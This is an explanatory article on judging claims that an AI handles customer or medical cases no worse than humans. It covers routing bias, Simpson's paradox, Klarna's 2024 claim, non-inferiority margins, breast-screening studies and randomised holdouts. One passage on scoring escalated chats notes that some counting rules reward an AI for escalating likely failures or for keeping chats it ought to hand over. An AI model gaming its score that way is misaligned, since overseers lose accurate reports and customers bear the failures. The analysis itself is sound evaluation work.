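# Measuring whether AI handles cases no worse than humans when cases are not assigned at random

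## Why comparing the AI's cases with the humans' cases misleads

Many organisations now split work between an AI system and people. A shop's chat assistant answers the messages it can and passes the others to staff. A hospital may let software clear some scans and send the rest to radiologists. Managers and regulators want to know whether the AI handles its cases at least as well as people would have. The evidence is often a comparison of the average result on the AI's cases with the average result on the people's cases. Because the cases were not assigned at random, the two averages describe different work, and the difference between them can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Finding out what people would have achieved on the AI's cases is a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under a different choice.

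In the shop, each incoming message is a case. The routing rule is whatever determines whether the assistant or a member of staff handles it, such as a confidence score, a list of topics or the customer's own preference. Cases that the AI handles to the end are AI-kept cases, and cases that go to a human, before or after the AI starts, are escalated cases. Suppose the shop counts a case as resolved when the customer does not come back with the same problem. The raw gap is the average result on AI-kept cases minus the average result on escalated cases. If the gap is positive, the shop might well conclude that its AI outperforms its staff.

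### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive in a month, of which 700 are simple (where is my parcel?) and 300 are hard (a disputed charge on an order the customer has half returned). The AI handles 650 of the simple cases and 50 of the hard ones, and staff handle the other 50 simple and 250 hard cases. The AI resolves 92% of its simple cases and 50% of its hard ones, while staff resolve 96% and 70% of theirs, so the AI is worse at both kinds.

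The totals show the opposite. The AI resolves 598 simple and 25 hard cases, or 623 of 700 (89.0%). Staff resolve 48 simple and 175 hard cases, or 223 of 300 (74.3%). The raw gap is 14.7 points in the AI's favour. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because 93% of the AI's cases are simple, compared with only 17% of the staff's.

A fair comparison needs both the result if the AI handled a case and the result if a human did. In the potential outcomes framework, both results are well defined for every case, but the shop sees only one. It never learns how a clerk would have handled a message that the assistant answered. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to AI systems that hand some of their predictions to a human expert. It points out that researchers in that field usually report only the final accuracy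 of the human and AI team, which doesn't show what handing over those predictions contributed.

In an invented shop both outcomes can go into a table. A real shop would have only the two figures marked "seen".

| Set of cases | Resolved if the AI handles them | Resolved if humans handle them |
|---|---|---|
| 700 AI-kept cases | 89.0% (seen) | 94.1% |
| 300 escalated cases | 57.0% | 74.3% (seen) |
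| All 1,000 cases | 79.4% | 88.2% |

The raw gap sets the top left figure against the middle right one, so it changes the worker and the work at the same time. Adding and subtracting the missing figure at the top right separates the two changes. Write Y(AI) and Y(H) for a case's two potential outcomes and E for an average over the cases named after the bar:

E[Y(AI) | kept] − E[Y(H) | escalated]
= (E[Y(AI) | kept] − E[Y(H) | kept]) + (E[Y(H) | kept] − E[Y(H) | escalated])

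The first bracket is the effect on AI-kept cases, 89.0 − 94.1 = −5.1 points. The second is the difference in case mix, 94.1 − 74.3 = +19.8 points. They add up to the raw gap of +14.7 points.

The second bracket compares how humans would do on the AI's cases with how they do on their own. The routing rule alone determines this difference, which in this shop gives the AI a lead of almost 20 points however well it performs. The AI's resolution rate could fall to 75%, about 19 points below the human baseline for the same cases, and still be higher than the staff's.

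Breaking the results down by kind of case would reveal the reversal in this example, because two labels capture everything that matters about difficulty. Real cases also differ in ways that the database doesn't record, such as a customer's tone or an odd detail in the third message, and a routing rule may depend on those differences.

The split can also use the AI as the reference: 89.0 − 57.0 = +32.0 for case mix, and 57.0 − 74.3 = −17.3 for the effect of having the AI take over the escalated cases. Palomba and colleagues concentrate on this second quantity. They treat the handover to a human as the intervention, which reverses the sign, so in their terms the shop gains 17.3 points on the cases it escalates. The quantity is often easy to obtain, because a developer can run the model again on cases that went to the expert and compare the two answers. As they note, nobody has the expert's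 answers for the cases the model kept. A claim that the AI is no worse than humans on those cases needs these missing answers. Even rerunning the model works best for predictions with a known right answer. A chat assistant can draft a second reply to an old message, but there is no customer reaction to measure.

### Which effect a decision needs

The answer to "Is the AI as good as our people?" depends on which cases the question covers. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate for a specified set of cases. The table gives three estimands that matter in practice.

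The effect on AI-kept cases is −5.1 points. Humans would have resolved 659 of those 700 cases, and the AI resolved 623, which is 36 fewer. This is the relevant number for a manager deciding whether the AI should keep handling these cases. Most people would also assume that a company is talking about this effect when it says its AI matches its staff.

If the AI took every case, the result would be 79.4%, compared with 88.2% if humans took every case, an effect of −8.8 points. This is called the average treatment effect, and it is relevant to a plan to close the human desk. It is worse than the −5.1 points for the cases the AI handles now because it also includes the cases the AI escalates, where it trails humans by 17.3 points.

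The whole-service effect compares the mixed service with one in which humans handle every case. The mixed service resolves 623 + 223 = 846 cases, or 84.6%, while the all-human service resolves 88.2%, so the effect is −3.6 points. A shop deciding whether to use the AI at all needs this figure to weigh the shortfall against the wages and waiting time the AI saves. The shop should separately decide how large a shortfall to accept, called the margin, before seeing any results.

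Both −5.1 and −3.6 come from the same 36 lost cases, divided first by the 700 that the AI kept and then by all 1,000. The whole-service effect equals the share of cases the AI keeps times the effect on those cases, here 0.7 × −5.1. A company whose AI keeps a small share of cases can therefore report a whole-service effect close to zero even if the AI does badly on nearly all of them. The equation also assumes that humans handle the escalated cases exactly as well as they would have in an all-human service. Palomba and colleagues adopt a general form of this assumption in their framework, that the outcome of one case does not depend on where the others go. Staff who handle only hard messages all day may tire, or may do better because they have more time for each one, and in either case the equation no longer holds.

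All of these numbers depend on the routing rule as much as on the AI. Of the 36 lost cases, 26 are simple and 10 are hard, although the AI keeps only 50 hard cases. If the shop sent those 50 to its staff, the effect on AI-kept cases would improve from −5.1 to −4.0 and the whole-service effect from −3.6 to −2.6, with no change to the AI. A company that reports progress from one year to the next may therefore have improved its model or changed its routing rule.

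### Klarna's claim of February 2024

The best-known public claim of this kind came from the Swedish payments company Klarna. On 27 February, Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was "on par with human agents in regard to customer satisfaction score". It also reported that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25% and that customers completed their errands in less than 2 minutes, down from 11. The same figures appear in *Klarna*, a customer story on OpenAI's own site.

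In its announcement, Klarna did not give the satisfaction scores, say how many customers answered the survey, or explain which human chats it used for the comparison. If it compared the assistant's chats with those that human agents handled in the same month, "on par" means a raw gap of about zero. That implies an effect of zero only if both groups of customers were equally easy to please. If the case mix had favoured the assistant by 5 points, equal scores would mean that the assistant did 5 points worse than humans would have done on the same chats.

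Public remarks suggest that Klarna's assistant got easier chats than the human agents did, but they don't show how much easier. Klarna listed refunds, cancellations, disputes and invoice errors among the assistant's tasks, so its work was not limited to trivial requests, though the company did not state how many disputes it finished without help. Customers could also still choose a live agent, so their preferences partly determined who handled each chat. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024, found that it recited documentation and quickly passed him on. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him describing it as basically "a filter to get to customer support". Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told the trade publication CX Dive (2025) that the assistant was taking the high-volume, low-complexity requests,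 and that satisfaction scores generally hold steady when a company automates the right requests. According to CX Dive, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later gave "did I pay Klarna?" as an example of the simple questions that had made the switch possible.

Klarna has since partly changed course. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in how Klarna organised its service and that the result was "lower quality", as Ivanova reported. Klarna began recruiting human agents again, though a spokesperson said it was still "AI-first". Later that month Klarna told investors that customer satisfaction had held steady since the launch and that customer service costs had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction in two years, according to CX Dive. The two statements about quality conflict less than they seem to. The satisfaction claim compares the whole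 service before and after the launch, and much else at Klarna changed over that period. Siemiatkowski didn't specify which cases had "lower quality", and since he went on to promise investment in human support, he may have meant the human agents' service as much as the assistant's. Neither statement shows the AI's effect on the cases it kept.

The later figures do not give it either, because they measure volume and cost. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In the interview that CX Dive covered, he also described satisfaction with the agents whom Klarna now hires directly, many of them keen customers of the company, as "through the roof". The human baseline therefore depends on which agents the company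 uses for comparison, since an assistant that matched the outsourced agents of 2023 might fall well short of the new ones.

Klarna could have tested its claim in the first month, most directly with a human holdout, in which a random share of the chats that the assistant would have taken go to human agents instead. One percent of 2.3 million chats is 23,000. If one in ten of those customers had answered the survey and about 80% of those who answered were satisfied, the human baseline would have had a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±1.6 points, narrow enough to tell parity from a serious shortfall. Klarna would also have needed the response rates on both sides, since a customer who gives up on a chat may never see the survey. It would also have needed a rule for chats that began with the assistant and ended with a person. If a customer gets nowhere with the assistant for five minutes, moves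 to a human agent and then gives a low mark, recording that mark against the agent lowers the human score for something the AI did.

Klarna's claim about its early 2024 assistant is outdated as evidence of what AI can do, because the assistant ran on models that are now several generations old. But companies still make claims of the same form. Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (roughly, "Customers like the AI's manner better than the human one"), interviewed Rolf Njor Jensen, technology chief at the digital bank Lunar. Jensen said that 80% of customer sessions end without escalation and that 70% of those receive the top rating in the bank's own surveys, a higher share than when humans answered everything.

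Here the AI's record covers only the sessions it kept, while the human record covers every session from an earlier period, including the difficult ones. In the invented shop, the same comparison would be between the AI's 89.0% and the 88.2% that humans achieve on all 1,000 cases, so an AI that is worse at both kinds of case would lead by 0.8 points. Lunar's figures also don't show whether the service as a whole improved or declined. If the rated sessions are typical, the AI earns top marks in 56% of all sessions (70% of the 80% it kept). Depending on how customers in the escalated fifth felt, the total for the service could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. By Jensen's account, the all-human share was below 70%, which could be higher or lower than that total.

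### How the form of routing sets the direction of the bias

The case-mix term involves only human results, so its direction depends on whether humans would do better on the cases the AI keeps or on the cases they receive. If the AI keeps the cases that are easier for humans, the raw gap goes up. But cases that are hard for software may not be hard for people, and some routing rules have little to do with difficulty.

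Many systems route cases by a score and a threshold. When the score is the AI's confidence, the AI keeps the cases that are easy for it. People mostly find the same cases easy, so the raw gap makes the AI look better than it is. The systems that Palomba and colleagues study usually work differently. Their score estimates whether the human is more likely than the model to be right, and the operator sets the threshold so that the model keeps a chosen share of cases. This rule gives the AI the cases where people are least likely to outperform it, which can include cases that people do badly. If radiologists struggle with one type of blurred image and the software handles it adequately, the software will get the blurred images, the radiologists will get the clear ones, and the raw gap will understate the AI's relative performance.

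A topic rule assigns whole categories of cases to either the AI or staff, for example delivery questions to the AI and disputes to staff. Companies tend to automate the routine categories first, which again makes the AI look better than it is. And once every delivery question goes to the AI, there are no longer any human results on delivery questions to compare with the AI's.

Rules based on time or staffing can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose a shop uses its AI only at night, when fewer customers write but a larger share of them have serious problems. The AI gets 100 simple and 100 hard cases, and the day staff get 600 simple and 200 hard ones. The AI resolves 97% of its simple cases and 75% of its hard ones, while the staff resolve 96% and 70%. Overall, the AI scores 86.0% and the staff score 89.5%. The raw gap of −3.5 points combines an effect on AI-kept cases of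 +3.0 and a case-mix difference of −6.5. A manager who looked only at the overall scores would switch off the AI, even though it does better on both simple and hard cases.

When customers choose between the AI and a person, the choice depends on both the difficulty of their case and their own preferences. Customers with quick questions are likely to accept the AI, while those with complicated ones are likely to ask for a person, which favours the AI on resolution rates. Preferences matter too, especially for satisfaction scores. People who dislike talking to software leave for the human queue, and those who stay are inclined to rate the AI kindly. Their good ratings are genuine, and using the AI instead of a person may have almost no effect on satisfaction in the cases the AI keeps. But that result would not carry over to the people who left if the company removed the human option. The bias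 can also work against the AI. If a company's most loyal customers ask for a person and give high marks whoever answers, the human average rises regardless of how well the agents work.

Workers can also influence which cases the AI handles. A clerk may pick cases from a shared queue, and a doctor may decide when to consult the software, as radiologists did in a German study of mammography screening. A cautious worker takes the worrying cases and leaves the routine ones to the AI, which makes the AI look good. A worker paid by the number of cases closed has reason to do the opposite, taking the quick cases and leaving the awkward ones to the AI. Either way, the worker acts on impressions that are seldom recorded, so the difference in case mix is hard to correct afterwards.

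Handing cases over midway produces the strongest bias in the AI's favour, because the routing rule reacts to the AI's own failures. Suppose the assistant in the first shop starts on all 1,000 cases, and a perfect monitor passes staff every case the assistant fails to resolve. The assistant would resolve 794 cases and the other 206 would drop out of its record, so its score on AI-kept cases would be 100%. A far weaker assistant with the same monitor would also score 100%. A meaningful comparison has to include every case the AI started. The score can be even more misleading if the company counts every case that isn't escalated as resolved, because that includes customers who give up in the middle of a chat and never reach a human.

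Real services combine these forms. At Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, a language model first sorted chats into those the AI might take and those that went straight to people, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. Fewer than 10% of chats qualified for the AI. An algorithm then monitored the qualifying chats and flagged those at risk of failure for a human to finish, and staff could also step in on their own judgement. The chats the AI completed alone had therefore passed three filters, each of which tended to remove cases the AI would have handled badly.

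## Turning "no worse than human" into a test

No study can prove that an AI is literally "no worse than human", because any sample leaves some uncertainty about the difference. Even if the AI and the staff perform identically, the data can't rule out a small enough shortfall. Data can support the weaker claim that any shortfall is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Klarna's "on par" claim didn't specify a margin, so nobody could say which result would have contradicted it.

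### The rule and the interval

The method comes from drug trials that compare a new medicine with an established one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, and the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the rule. Write p(H) for the success rate of humans on a stated set of cases, p(AI) for the AI's success rate on the same kind of cases, and M for the margin. The two competing hypotheses are:

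Null hypothesis: p(H) − p(AI) ≥ M (the AI is worse by at least the margin)
Alternative: p(H) − p(AI) < M (the AI is worse by less than the margin, equal or better)

The burden of proof is on the AI, because the null hypothesis stands until the data reject it. The analyst estimates the shortfall and puts a 95% confidence interval around it. With n cases on each side, the interval is the observed shortfall plus or minus

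1.96 × √( [p(AI)(1 − p(AI)) + p(H)(1 − p(H))] / n )

The AI passes if the upper end of the interval is below M. Only the upper end counts, so this is a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, and an AI whose true shortfall equals M passes about one time in 40. The calculation assumes that both sides received the same mix of cases, as they would under random assignment. Without random assignment, the raw gap can also reflect differences between the cases, and a narrow interval does not correct for that.

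Suppose a shop randomly assigns 100 chats to its staff and 100 to its AI. Staff resolve 94 and the AI resolves 88, a shortfall of 6 points with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 13.9. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference. That doesn't establish parity, because the AI may still resolve almost 14 fewer chats in every 100 than staff do. It fails a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, because the interval extends above 2. Smaller studies are more likely to find no significant difference. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares AI agents with people at working out what compiled software does, uses a non-inferiority test for this reason.

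In a large study, by contrast, the AI can be significantly worse than the staff and still pass. With 10,000 chats on each side and rates of 94.0% for staff and 93.0% for the AI, the interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, which is entirely above zero but below a 2-point margin. A company that reports such a result should give the interval and not only say that the AI passed.

Careless measurement also favours the AI. Noise tends to hide differences, which makes a study that looks for a difference fail but, as the FDA warns, can make a non-inferiority study pass falsely. If the shop's records misclassify one chat in five at random, a true shortfall of 5 points appears as 3.

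### Choosing the margin

For drugs, the FDA defines two margins: M1 is the whole benefit of the established drug over a placebo, and M2 is the largest loss of that benefit that doctors would accept. In trials, streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, cut mortality by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA decided that a successor, reteplase, should keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so its trial had to rule out mortality 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase.

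A company that claims its AI matches its staff needs the second kind of margin, which limits how much worse than the staff the AI can be. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comment until May 2026, distinguishes showing that a treatment is better than no treatment from showing that it is not unacceptably worse than the alternative. For the second objective, the sponsor cannot justify the margin just by setting it at a fixed fraction of the old treatment's benefit. The sponsor also has to explain what losing that fraction would mean for patients.

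The shop would therefore naturally start with harm, asking what happens to a customer whose problem stays unresolved and how many more such customers it could justify in public. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy but advises a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

Cost can set an upper limit on the margin. If the AI saves $2 per chat and an unresolved chat costs the shop $50, the savings are gone once the AI's resolution rate is 4 percentage points below the human rate. Whether savings can also justify a wider margin is disputed. The FDA allows a larger margin for a drug with another important advantage, such as fewer side effects. Under the EMA draft, sponsors could not use assumed advantages this way at the planning stage, and would have to demonstrate the advantage separately and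 weigh it afterwards. The stricter rule suits AI services better, because the company keeps the savings while its customers bear the failures.

A third approach bases the margin on how much humans differ from one another. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), on software that detects seizures in newborns, takes each human expert in turn as the reference, measures how far the other experts' scores differ, and uses the smallest of the resulting bounds as the margin. Taking the smallest is a sensible precaution because if a shop's clerks resolve between 88% and 97% of similar chats, a margin of nine points would let the AI pass by only matching the worst clerk.

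The same absolute margin can be strict for common outcomes and very loose for rare ones. If staff fail on 6% of chats, a 2-point margin allows the AI up to a third more failures. If staff make a serious error, such as refunding the wrong person, in 1% of chats, the same margin allows the AI up to three times as many. A relative margin, such as "at most a third more errors than humans", avoids this problem. The FDA gives an example in which a drug always cuts the failure rate by a quarter, but the absolute reduction ranges from 5 to 20 points depending on how ill the patients are. It considers the relative measure more stable in such cases. Similarly, when a shop restricts its AI to easier chats, human failures on those chats become rarer, so an unchanged absolute margin becomes looser.

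### How many cases the test needs

The number of cases in each arm (the AI's and the humans') is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p(AI)(1 − p(AI)) + p(H)(1 − p(H))] / (M − s)²

Here s is the true shortfall the planners expect, 1.96 is the critical value for a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, and 1.28 gives 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing if the planners' expectation is right. If both success rates are 94%, s is zero and the term in brackets equals 0.1128. A 2-point margin then needs about 2,960 cases per arm. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples that to about 11,850.

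The required number of cases is sensitive to s. With a 2-point margin, the test needs about 12,770 cases per arm if the AI is really 1 point worse, at 93%, but only about 1,210 if it is 1 point better. Rare outcomes also require many cases. Ruling out a one-third increase in an error that humans make in 1% of cases takes about 18,700 cases per arm.

The invented shop from the previous section, whose AI keeps 700 chats a month, would need more than eight months of those chats to test a 2-point margin and almost three years to test a 1-point margin. It may be tempted to use 500 chats per arm and set the margin at about 5 points because that is what the sample can support. Regulators differ on how much such practical limits may influence the margin. The FDA accepts that large heart trials rarely aim to preserve more than half of a drug's benefit, partly because the trials would become too big.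 The EMA draft calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because it is achievable, and says sponsors should admit that they cannot show what they hoped to.

### Which humans set the baseline

The law gives little help in choosing a comparator. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems without setting a number or saying whether the standard is an average human or the best one. In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on the choice of comparator in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the paper suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median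 clinician, and leaves open whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists.

In UK breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's AI system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those both readers had missed. Before the study began, they set a margin of 5 percentage points and chose the first reader as the main comparator because they considered this the fairest comparison with a typical human reader. In four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the first reader is also a closer match for an AI that works alone.

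The AI found 54.1% of the cancers and the first reader found 43.7%, so the AI was superior on sensitivity. On specificity, the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared, the AI scored 94.3% and the first reader 95.2%, which is within the 5-point margin. But a 5-point margin allows a much larger relative increase in false alarms than in missed cancers. The first reader raised a false alarm for 4.8% of women without cancer, and the margin would have allowed 9.8%, more than twice as many. The AI's rate was 5.7%, almost a fifth higher than the first reader's.

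The AI also passed against the second reader and the consensus after arbitration, but its advantage was smaller. For invasive cancers, it led the first reader by 11 points and the consensus by 8. Among women attending their first screening, it recalled 7.1% for further tests, which was 40% fewer than the first reader (11.8%) but only about 16% fewer than the consensus (8.5%).

In a Danish breast-screening study, whether AI did worse than humans depended on how it was used and which humans it was compared with. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system on 257,671 mammograms, with its threshold set to match the first reader's specificity. The AI alone found 58.6% of the cancers, compared with 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for two readers with arbitration. When the AI replaced the first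 reader in a simulated team, the team found 74.6%, which Elhakim and colleagues describe as no significant difference from the human team. They set no margin for an acceptable shortfall, so readers have to decide for themselves how large a shortfall the data exclude.

The AI should usually be compared with whoever would have handled the case without it. In a shop, that is the ordinary mix of staff on duty. If the AI would replace a team's decision, it should be compared with that decision. If it would replace one member, the team with the AI should be compared with the team without it. An expert baseline, such as the top human performers in *Humans vs. Machines*, supports a stronger claim than most deployment decisions need.

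A human baseline can also go out of date. Drug regulators speak of the constancy assumption, that the old treatment works as well now as it did in past trials. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system silently at two London services in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds based on data from around 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The services had newer machines, and the human readers had become more specific, so a human baseline from the old records would have been out of date too. Measuring humans and AI over the same weeks avoids this problem.

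Staff may also use AI tools, such as software that drafts replies. If they would keep those tools in an all-human service, the baseline should include them. The AI should also be evaluated as it would be used. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA paper proposes evaluating the final product users meet, not just the underlying model. For a service with routing, that product includes the routing rule.

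### How to count escalated cases

Suppose the invented shop's assistant now starts all 1,000 chats, finishes 700 and hands the other 300 to staff. As before, the AI resolves 623 and staff resolve 223. Three rules for counting the escalated chats give three different scores.

| Rule for escalated chats | Score | Human baseline | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as AI failures | 62.3% | 88.2% (all chats) | 25.9 points |
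| Leave out as neutral | 89.0% | 94.1% (AI-kept chats) | 5.1 points |
| Count by final result | 84.6% | 88.2% (all chats) | 3.6 points |

A company can manipulate its result under each rule by choosing which chats go to staff and when. If the rule leaves out escalated chats, an AI scores higher by escalating every chat it is likely to fail. The comparison favors the AI even more if the company, like Lunar, sets that score against a human record that covers all chats.

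Counting by final result gives the AI credit for the staff's work. If the AI remains 5.1 points worse on the chats it keeps, the overall shortfall falls below 2 points once it keeps fewer than 39% of all its chats. The EMA draft addresses the same problem in drug trials. When patients switch from the new treatment to the comparator, it advises against simply counting their final outcomes as if the switch did not matter. It also advises against leaving out patients because of such events, so it does not support the neutral rule either.

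If escalations count as failures, every handover lowers the AI's score. The company can avoid this by sending difficult chats to staff before the AI starts, so they are never counted. The rule also encourages the AI to keep chats it should hand over, which may be worse for customers than gaming the score.

Counting by final result is still the right choice for measuring the whole-service effect, as long as the criterion limits dilution. For example, it can set a minimum share of chats that the AI must finish alone and scale the margin by that share. If the shop accepts a success rate up to 2 points lower on chats the AI keeps, and the AI must keep at least 70% of chats, the margin for all chats is 1.4 points. At a human success rate of 88.2%, the test needs about 11,160 chats per arm.

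### Several outcomes, subgroups and successive versions

Most services care about more than one outcome, and changing the threshold can often improve one and worsen another. In the Danish study, a lower threshold let the AI match the first reader on cancers found but also led to 48% more recalls. If a company may claim success when any one of three independent outcomes passes, the risk of a false pass rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Requiring all three to pass removes that problem, but with 90% power for each, an AI that truly equals humans passes all three only 73% of the time, so the study needs more cases.

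An average can also hide a group on which the AI does badly. If the AI equals staff on the 90% of chats that are simple and is 15 points worse on the rest, its overall shortfall is 1.5 points, inside a 2-point margin. Testing each group separately requires far more data. In the Google evaluation, the AI failed the 5-point margin on sensitivity for two groups, women from the most deprived tenth of areas and women of mixed ethnicity. In the first group, the AI was 7 points ahead of the first reader, but the interval ran from 10 points behind to 24 ahead. The second group contained only 21 cancers. These failures reflect a lack of evidence more than a fault in the AI. Kelly and colleagues estimate that each group would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

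Groups defined by equipment or type of case deserve the same attention. About 4% of the mammograms came from a newer scanner model, and the AI recalled 10.9% of those women, compared with 6.3% of women scanned on the same maker's older model. This difference barely affected the overall result, but the problem became serious in 2023, when the system read images from newer machines.

Repeated testing can let an AI get worse gradually. Suppose each new version only has to be non-inferior to the last one, with a 2-point margin. If four versions in a row pass but each is 1.5 points worse than the one before, the AI has lost 6 points. Drug researchers call this biocreep. The remedy is to compare every version with humans, and to keep measuring human performance.

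### What to fix in advance

Anyone who writes a criterion after seeing the results can always make it fit them. The FDA does not accept a company's claim of non-inferiority if the company set out to show superiority, failed, and only then chose a margin. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper offers little practical help with writing a criterion for generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the discussion paper covers performance standards without explaining how developers should build the design requirements behind them. The table below shows what a shop with the same mix of chats, but 20,000 a month, might write down before seeing any results.

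| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Cases | Every chat that arrives, including those customers abandon |
| Outcome | The customer does not return with the same problem within 14 days |
| Human baseline | Staff on duty in the same weeks, with their usual software, on randomly assigned chats |
| Margin and reason | 1.4 points over all chats, equal to 2 points on the 70% the AI must keep; based on harm to customers |
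| Rare harms | Wrong refunds at most a third more frequent than with staff |
| Escalated cases | Count by final result; the AI must finish at least 70% of chats alone |
| Test and sample | Upper end of the 95% interval below the margin; at least 11,160 chats per arm, more if the rare-harm test needs them; one analysis at the end |
| Several outcomes | Resolution and wrong refunds must both pass |
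| Subgroups | Disputed charges tested separately, with a 5-point margin |
| New versions | Each tested against current staff, never only against the previous version |

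## Assigning cases to AI or human at random

The most direct way to learn how well humans would do on the AI's cases is to send humans a random sample of them. Random selection is unrelated to how hard a case is, so the cases sent to humans and those left with the AI differ only by chance, both in what the database records and in what it leaves out.

In the breakdown of the raw gap, the case-mix term compared how humans would do on the AI's cases with how they do on their own. Under random assignment the two halves of that term have the same expected value:

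E[Y(H) | assigned to AI] = E[Y(H) | assigned to humans]

When cases are assigned at random, the case-mix term is zero on average, so the raw gap estimates the effect of using the AI. Any one study will still have some imbalance by chance. If 70% of a shop's chats are simple, the share of simple chats in a random group of 500 will usually be within 4 points of 70%, and in a group of 10,000 it will usually be within 1 point. The confidence interval accounts for this imbalance.

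### Which cases enter the draw

The shop from the worked example could run three different randomised experiments, all free of case-mix bias, but each would give a different answer.

| What the shop randomises | Result with the AI | Result with humans | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 chats, to the AI alone or to staff | 79.4% | 88.2% | −8.8 points |
| Only the 700 chats the routing rule gives the AI | 89.0% | 94.1% | −5.1 points |
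| All 1,000 chats, to the mixed service or to staff | 84.6% | 88.2% | −3.6 points |

The middle row gives the effect on AI-kept cases. To measure it, the shop has to apply the routing rule first, then randomly assign the chats marked for the AI to either the AI or a human. This works for triage, where the shop applies the rule before anyone replies.

It doesn't work when the AI starts a chat and may hand it over later, because nobody knows which of the staff's chats the AI would have kept. The shop then has to compare all the chats that began with the AI to all those that began with staff, which gives the −3.6 points in the bottom row. Dividing by the share of chats that the AI keeps (0.7) recovers the −5.1, but only if customers who reach staff after a failed attempt by the AI do as well as customers who went straight to staff. They may do worse, for example because they have already lost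 ten minutes.

### Cases, workers, sites or weeks

Randomising individual cases yields the most information per case, but both groups of cases are handled in the same workplace, so the AI's presence can affect the human results. If the AI takes half the chats, staff have shorter queues and more time for each customer, and their results may be better than an all-human service could achieve with the same number of staff.

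An employer can instead choose at random which workers get the AI, as an experiment at Alibaba did. This suits an AI that works alongside a person. But some workers may be much better than others, so the comparison needs many workers as well as many cases.

Randomising whole sites, such as clinics or branches, captures the effects on queues and staffing. The price is a loss of information, because cases from one site resemble each other. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the required number of cases grows:

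design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per site and ρ is the share of all variation that is between sites. With 20 sites, 500 chats per site and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is about 6, so the 10,000 chats give about as much precision as 1,670 independently assigned ones.

A company with a single site can randomise by time, switching the AI on in some weeks and off in others. Chats from the same week resemble each other, so this design also loses precision. Effects can carry over from one week to the next. For example, a customer whom the AI fails on Friday may write again on Monday, when staff are answering everything. If the company randomises by case instead, it can prevent this by assigning each customer once and keeping that assignment for every later contact.

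### Analysing by assignment

Random assignment makes the AI and human groups comparable at the start. Some cases then change hands because customers ask for a person, software crashes, or staff take over chats that are going badly. Grouping cases by who actually handled them therefore reintroduces selection bias.

Suppose a shop assigns 1,000 chats to its AI and 1,000 to staff, and each side would resolve 90% of them. In the AI's group, 100 angry customers demand a person, and only half of them get their problem resolved, whoever helps them. If the analyst leaves these 100 chats out, the AI's rate rises to 94.4% (850 of 900). If the analyst counts them as staff chats instead, the staff's rate also changes, falling to 86.4% (950 of 1,100), and the AI appears 8 points better than staff even though the two are equal.

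The remedy is to count every case in the group it was randomly assigned to, whatever happened later. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of offering the AI, including the effect of customers refusing it.

In a non-inferiority test, counting each case in the group it was assigned to can hide part of the AI's shortfall, because cases that cross over make the groups more alike. If staff end up handling a tenth of the chats assigned to the AI, a 5-point shortfall on the rest shrinks to 4.5 points across the whole group. The analyst should therefore report how many cases crossed over.

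### The human holdout

A company that already runs an AI service seldom wants to send half of its work back to people. It can use a human holdout instead. Suppose it holds back a random 10% of AI-eligible cases, success rates are 94% on both sides and the margin is 2 points. Adapting the earlier sample-size formula to unequal groups gives

held-back cases = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.94 × 0.06 × (1 + 1/9) / 0.02² ≈ 1,650

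and nine times as many AI cases, about 14,800. The 1/9 is the ratio of held-back cases to AI cases.

| Share sent to humans | Held-back cases | AI cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,960 | 2,960 | 5,920 |
| 10% | 1,650 | 14,800 | 16,450 |
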